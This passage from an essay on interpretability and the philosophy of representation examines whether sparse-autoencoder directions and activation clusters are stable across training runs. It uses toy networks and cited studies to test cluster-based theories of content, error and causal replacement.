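| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% of directions shared |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% of directions shared |
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 | 768 or 1,536 directions | 57% of the larger set had a close match |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | Directions returned in 75% of runs on average |

The models, layers and matching rules differ between rows, so the higher figure in the last row does not mean that the problem has gone away. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of directions were still unstable after ten times as much training. But they found that unstable directions matter less to the model. Removing them harmed its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable directions to make up for their being active less often. Unstable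 directions also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as words that start with certain letters.

As a group, the unstable directions occupied similar subspaces (smaller spaces within activation space) in every run. In an artificial test with 32 units, the team built activations from 80 directions spread through the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but recovered directions in the plane in only about a quarter of runs. They recovered the plane itself more reliably than any set of directions within it. The researchers propose that much, though not necessarily all, of the instability in real models has the same cause.

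Defenders of sparse autoencoders can thus reply that the important directions mostly return, and that researchers can select them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled directions from several runs and started a new autoencoder with the most frequent ones. After brief training, it rebuilt activations about as well as the earlier autoencoders and had fewer unstable directions. Changing the type of autoencoder also helps, but sometimes makes reconstruction less accurate. A ReLU autoencoder had 81% stable directions and explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 52% and 89% for the main TopK version.

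Stability also proved a useful check on interpretation. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most stable directions disappeared, but automatically written descriptions could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a direction reflects something the model learned.

None of these studies ran k-means on the same activations, so they do not show whether clusters or directions are more stable. They also kept the language model fixed and retrained only the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the learned directions are a useful way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the number of directions to suit the task.

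### Boundary points or whole groups

A single stability score does not show how the groups changed. Suppose 1,000 vectors form ten groups of 100. In one case, the second run moves 15 vectors from the edge of each group to the next group. In another, it merges two groups and splits a third in half, as k-means often does after poor initialization. The table gives each old group's overlap with its best match, which is the number of vectors the two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them.

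| Change | Vectors that disagree | Adjusted Rand index | Overlap of each old group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group exchanges 15 members | 15% | 0.71 | 0.74 for all ten |
| Two groups merge and one splits | 15% | 0.87 | 1 for seven, 0.5 for three |

The adjusted Rand index can be higher when three of ten groups fail to return than when all ten return with shifted edges. Researchers who want to know whether a particular group returns should therefore report the overlap for that group. They can also count how often each pair of vectors is grouped together over many runs. Vectors at a shifting edge will be with their old group in only some runs, while the group's core stays together.

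Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of data close to the borders of the best grouping sets an upper limit on instability, so the groups must be stable if hardly any vectors lie near a border. Stable groups can still have many vectors near their borders. On the evenly filled line, for example, k-means puts the borders in nearly the same places in every large sample, even though they run through regions as dense as any other. To find out whether a stable border follows a gap, a researcher has to measure how many vectors lie close to it.

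In sparse autoencoders, whole directions seem to change more often than edges. Paulo and Belrose found that most directions either had a close partner in the other autoencoder or were matched with something nearly unrelated. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found relatively few directions that return only some of the time. Similarly, the cluster of night pictures in CIFAR10 appeared in the training set but not in the test set. The test set may simply have too few such pictures to form a cluster, which a researcher could check by adding more and clustering again.

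## Whether unstable groups can carry content

On Shea's account, an activation vector gets its content from its cluster, so if the clusters change from one analysis to the next, the content changes too. This may not matter much when only a few vectors near the edges of clusters move, but it matters more when two clusterings fit a layer equally well and put the same vector into groups with different contents.

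### One vector in two clusters

Suppose a network searches a photo collection for pictures of dogs being walked. Its hidden layer has two units. The first is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and the second is 1 outdoors and 0 indoors, so the training pictures lie at the four corners of a square, like the earlier pictures of dogs and beaches. The output unit adds the two activations and labels the picture "dog walk" if the total exceeds 1.6.

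With 100 pictures of each kind, k-means with k = 2 can again split the pictures equally well into dogs and cats or into outdoor and indoor scenes. Whether a picture shows a dog walk depends on both the animal and the setting. Under Shea's rule, the clusters therefore represent "dog" and "cat" in the first clustering, and "outdoors" and "indoors" in the second.

A new picture of a goat on a hillside produces the vector (0.9, 0.9). Its components add up to 1.8, so the network wrongly answers "dog walk". The vector is 0.41 from both the centre of the dogs, at (1, 0.5), and the centre of the outdoor scenes, at (0.5, 1). A dog on an artificial lawn inside a shop produces the same vector and the same wrong answer.

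| Picture | Dogs and cats clustered | Outdoors and indoors clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Goat on a hillside | "dog": mistaken | "outdoors": correct |
| Dog on an indoor lawn | "dog": correct | "outdoors": mistaken |

The network's answer is wrong for both pictures, but the clustering determines whether the hidden layer has already made a mistake.

### The argument to indeterminate content

The example suggests a general argument:

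1. A hidden activation vector has the content of the cluster it belongs to.
2. Two clusterings of a layer can fit equally well and still put a vector into clusters with different contents.
3. When this happens, nothing about the network, its training or its surroundings makes one clustering the right one.
4. If neither clustering is the right one, there is no fact about which of the two contents the vector has.
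5. A vector is mistaken only if its content does not match the input.
6. So in such cases there is no fact about what the vector represents, and there may be no fact about whether it is mistaken.

The example shows only that the second premise can be true. None of the clustering studies described so far compared the contents that equally good clusterings would assign, so it is unclear how often the premise is true of trained networks.

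The conclusion would be damaging because a representation, unlike a correlation, can be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must explain how a state can have determinate content even though errors also cause it. The essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* adds that a state must misrepresent "by its own lights", without depending on an interpreter. A vector that is mistaken only under one researcher's clustering does not meet that standard.

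### Clear cases and borderline cases

One reply is that ordinary words have vague borders too. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line. Philosophers often generalise this into the rule that a claim is definitely true if it is true under every reasonable way of drawing the line.

The rule works well when clusterings disagree only about the edges of a cluster. Suppose 20 reasonable clusterings all contain a dog cluster. A vector that falls in it every time clearly represents a dog, while the content of a vector that falls in it only 12 times is uncertain.

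The rule does not help with the goat. The content is "dog" under one clustering and "outdoors" under the other, so only "dog or outdoors" holds under both. Neither picture in the table would then be misrepresented, since the goat is outdoors and the other animal is a dog. Vectors at the corner (1, 1) have the same problem, although they are as typical of their clusters as any others. There may therefore be no clear cases left when whole groups change.

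### Several groupings at once

A pluralist can reply that a vector can have both contents. If a wolf falls into a cluster for dogs inside a larger one for mammals, its vector misrepresents it as a dog but correctly represents it as a mammal. Similarly, the goat's vector could misrepresent the animal but correctly represent the place. In this example, the two clusterings have a common refinement, with one cluster for each corner of the square. The cluster for dogs outdoors then has the content "dog outdoors", which is false of both new pictures.

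This reply rejects the assumption that a vector can have only one of the contents, but it needs a limit. If the vectors formed a single round cloud, k-means with k = 2 could split it equally well in any direction. A pluralist who accepted every split would have to give each vector a content for every split whose sides happened to differ in some relevant way. Almost any new input would then count as a mistake under one of those contents.

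Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, defends a different pluralism, suggesting that what gives a state its content may vary between kinds of system. Correlation may matter most in some systems and map-like correspondence in others. This does not settle how to choose between two clusterings of the same layer in one network.

### Replacing activations

One clustering may fit the network's own processing better than others. To test this, a researcher can replace an activation vector with the centre of a cluster, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as expected from the clusters' proposed contents. Using the centre of the vector's own cluster should not change the answer, while using another cluster's centre should change it if the difference in content matters to the task.

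A second network has the same hidden layer, but its output unit ignores the place and answers "dog" if the first activation exceeds 0.6. The activations are the same as before, so k-means gives the same two clusterings. The table starts with a picture of a dog outdoors and shows each network's answer after each replacement.

| Replacement | Vector | Dog-walk network | Dog network |
|---|---|---|---|
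| None | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Centre of the dogs | (1, 0.5) | no | yes |
| Centre of the cats | (0, 0.5) | no | no |
| Centre of the outdoor scenes | (0.5, 1) | no | no |
| Centre of the indoor scenes | (0.5, 0) | no | no |

In the dog network, separating dogs from cats passes the test. Separating outdoors from indoors fails, because replacing an outdoor picture's vector with the outdoor centre changes the answer. This fact favours one clustering over the other, so the third premise is false for this network. In the dog-walk network, both clusterings fail for the same reason. With four clusters, the centres lie at the corners and every prediction is correct.

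*Representation with a capital ‘R’*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, gives a real example of equally good fits with different causal implications. The researchers used one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to predict activity in a face-sensitive region of a person's brain, and calculated the weights of the layer's units in two ways. The two sets predicted responses to new images about equally well. For each set, the researchers then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured how much worse AlexNet recognised each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of deficits correlated at only 0.149. The study compared weights rather than clusters, but two clusterings that describe a layer equally well could differ in the same way.

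*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, on which later processing must be sensitive to what a state is about, not merely to its position in a space. Shea notes that people who believe in internal representations usually hold that these representations affect one another only through properties other than their content. If they are right, no physical system could meet the standard on its strictest reading. A more reasonable standard would require that a change of position alter behaviour in the way the proposed content predicts. A replacement test can check this, even though it only moves vectors from one position to another.

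### Replacements that the network never produces

The centres in the last table are artificial. Every training picture lies at a corner of the square, so none produces (1, 0.5). This doesn't matter in the dog network, because the output ignores the second unit. In the dog-walk network, the dog cluster might fail only because the network never normally receives this vector. Substituting actual members of the cluster for its centre removes this doubt. Half of the training pictures of dogs produce (1, 0), and substituting that vector also changes the answer to no, so the dog cluster does fail.

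*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common ways of altering activations often produce unnatural vectors. The paper tested three methods: adding the difference between two group means, rebuilding vectors with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned component between inputs. All three produced vectors that differed from the natural ones by more than natural variation would explain.

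Grant and colleagues also built a small example to show how this can mislead. Three ReLU units read a vector (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). Their totals are

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5

x₂ − 0.5

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The score is the sum of the three activations, and a positive score means class A. The researchers turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last row of the table shows the same formulas applied to the centre of class A.

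| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
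| Centre of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both altered vectors get a positive score, so the network answers A for both. The first gets its whole score from unit 3, which no natural vector activates, so its score is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

The centre of class A has the opposite problem. Its score is zero, although every natural member has a positive score. The centre lies halfway between two kinds of member, where neither unit 1 nor unit 2 exceeds its threshold. A researcher who used the centre as a replacement would wrongly conclude that the cluster is unrelated to the answer A.

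An artificial vector can also work in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and a number representing the context. The first altered vector is classified as A when this number is below 0.75 and as C when it is above 0.75, but natural vectors are never classified as C when the number is below 1. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this failure.

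They recommend testing in several contexts and reporting how much the altered vectors differ from natural ones, leaving out differences that the next layers ignore. They also tried a penalty that pulls altered vectors towards an average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a language model based on Llama, this reduced the difference without making the intervention less accurate. They warn that smaller differences do not rule out hidden effects, and the centre of class A shows that an average can be a poor replacement. For clusters, the safest test replaces vectors with actual members of the cluster and checks that no unit turns on only because of the replacement.

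### Harding's criteria

In 2023, Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out three criteria for testing what a language model represents. One of her examples imagines that the model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain this by saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb, but testing that explanation requires knowing what it would be for BERT to represent a part of speech, and to get one wrong. According to Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets these conditions:

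- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation vector can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She treats these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and proposes to test them by using probes and changing activations.

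Clusters easily meet the first condition. In the dog-walk network, a vector's cluster gives one bit of information about the animal under one clustering and one bit about the place under the other. The condition about use is harder to meet. Replacement tests are one way to check it, and they show that the dog-walk network uses the first unit's information but not the second's.

On Harding's account, the vehicle is the whole set of activation vectors that the task's inputs produce, not a cluster, so the same vehicle can represent several properties. A vector is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. In the dog-walk network, the goat's vector raises the output unit's total much as the vector for a dog outdoors would, so it misrepresents the animal but represents the place correctly, whichever clustering the researcher prefers.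 The account avoids the argument to indeterminacy by rejecting its first premise, that a vector gets its content from a cluster.

Judgements of error still depend on what the system is supposed to do. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in several fields, argues that brain responses to objects that look like faces count as mistakes only if one assumes a task, such as detecting real faces, or a format in which later stages can use the information. Artificial networks have known training goals and weights, which settle much of the question of task and format. But Harding notes that language models are often trained in several stages with different goals, which makes it harder to say which task sets the standard.

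Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone finds any address in the city, not just one. Yetman therefore requires a representation to carry information the system can exploit, and to play a causal role in behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change slightly. By this standard, a group found with pictures of dogs and cats should still predict the network's behaviour when the pictures include wolves and foxes.

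Yetman also drops the condition about misrepresentation. A map that is correct only about highways serves a driver who stays on them, and someone who systematically misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost. A map's accuracy therefore does not by itself explain success or failure. But the highway map is wrong about the side streets, and a theory of content still needs a criterion for when a vector misrepresents something, even if the error does not affect behaviour.

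Yetman's positive case is that some language models succeed on inputs they could not have memorised. One model was trained on Othello games that left out a quarter of the possible game tree, yet 99.98% of its moves in a test on ordinary games were legal. A critic might reply that such models only retrieve approximate matches, as a program might translate "kitty" the same way as "kitten" because the words share pairs of letters. Yetman answers that the program's stored groups would then be representations too. But that program works by using its groups, whereas a researcher who clusters activation vectors has to show separately that the network uses the groups.

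### Inside and outside the system

Shea argued in his thesis that the vehicles of content must be identifiable from inside a system. The activations in a cluster are internally similar in that they are near each other in activation space. But one can divide that space into regions of nearby points in indefinitely many ways, so Shea uses the training samples to select the right division. He calls this position a moderate externalism.

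By 2013, Shea was putting more emphasis on the system's surroundings. He describes a machine that takes in two sets of shapes. It cuts each shape in the first set into as many parts as there are shapes in the second set, cuts each shape in the second set into as many parts as there are shapes in the first, and then merges the parts in pairs. For example, two shapes with a total area of 5 and three shapes with a total area of 7 produce six shapes with a total area of 12, so the machine has multiplied the numbers of shapes and added the areas.

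If a school uses the machine to teach multiplication, each shape is a vehicle, whatever its exact size. If a printer uses it to estimate how much ink two designs need, the areas matter, however they are divided into shapes. The inside of the machine is the same in both cases. Shea concludes that a system's task helps determine its vehicles, provided that each type of vehicle corresponds to something one can specify inside the system.

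The two works are compatible, since in both the system's internals supply the candidates and something outside the system selects among them. But the thesis emphasises training samples and the later paper emphasises the task, and samples can affect clusters even when the task stays the same. Suppose the sample for the dog-walk network contains 110 dogs outdoors, 90 dogs indoors, and 100 cats in each place. Separating dogs from cats now gives a J of 99.5, slightly better than the 99.75 from separating outdoors from indoors. If ten indoor dogs replace ten of the outdoor cats, the two values swap and separating outdoors from indoors becomes better, even though the network and its task have not changed.

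Shea's thesis avoids some of this arbitrariness because it uses the samples that trained the network, except those the network gets wrong. The network's history determines which samples these are, so clusters from a researcher's later selection count on Shea's account only if they match the clusters from the training data. Even the full training set can leave a tie, as it does when all four kinds of picture are equally common.

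Shea also accepts that two networks with identical weights could have different vehicles if they learned from different samples. But replacing the same vectors in both networks would change their outputs in the same way. If their clusters differ, the replacement test might support one set and not the other, regardless of how each network was trained. So if vehicles are meant to explain how a network works, the task and the later layers are a better basis than the sample for choosing a clustering.

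Some vehicles may not be groups of points. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) examines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system such as a neural network. It accepts that Shea's sets of points can serve as vehicles when, for instance, a flat border separates one value of a variable from another. But in one of its examples, no set of points can have the content "the two shapes are the same". There, the paper identifies the vehicle with the operations that make the system represent this content. Clustering would not find such a vehicle, even if the clusters were stable.

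### Which claims about content survive

The difficulties in the earlier sections affect some claims about content more than others. The table compares three claims about a network that sorts pictures of animals.

| Difficulty | "This vector represents a dog because it is in the dog cluster" | "Later layers use this layer's difference between dogs and cats" | "This layer has exactly 20 representation types" |
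|---|---|---|---|
| Wide layers | Survives if enough vectors reveal the groups and this one falls well inside | Survives, since the test does not depend on distances | Needs many vectors of every type |
| Choice of layer | Holds only for the named layer | Holds only for the named layer | Holds only for the named layer |
| Rescaling of ReLU units | Fails if the groups change | Survives, if the replacements are actual vectors | Fails if the number of groups changes |
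| Shifting edges | Survives for vectors in the core | Survives | Survives |
| Different whole groups | Fails, unless a causal test selects one grouping | Survives | Fails, unless a causal test selects one grouping |

The claim in the middle column still holds after rescaling because each original vector has a rescaled counterpart with the same effect on the output. It also does not require clustering, since a researcher can use the picture labels to replace the vectors of dogs with those of cats. But it is weaker than the other two claims because it does not imply that the vectors fall into types.

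Even this claim does not fully determine the content. All the training animals in the dog-walk network were dogs or cats, so the first unit might respond to dogs or to any animal that isn't a cat. Replacing a dog's vector with a cat's would have the same effect in either case. The goat's vector misrepresents the animal if the content is "dog", but not if it is "not a cat". Shea's rule favours "dog", because whether a picture shows a dog walk depends on whether the animal is a dog. Testing the unit on pictures of goats and foxes would show which animals it responds to, but deciding which of those responses are mistakes would still require a theory of content.
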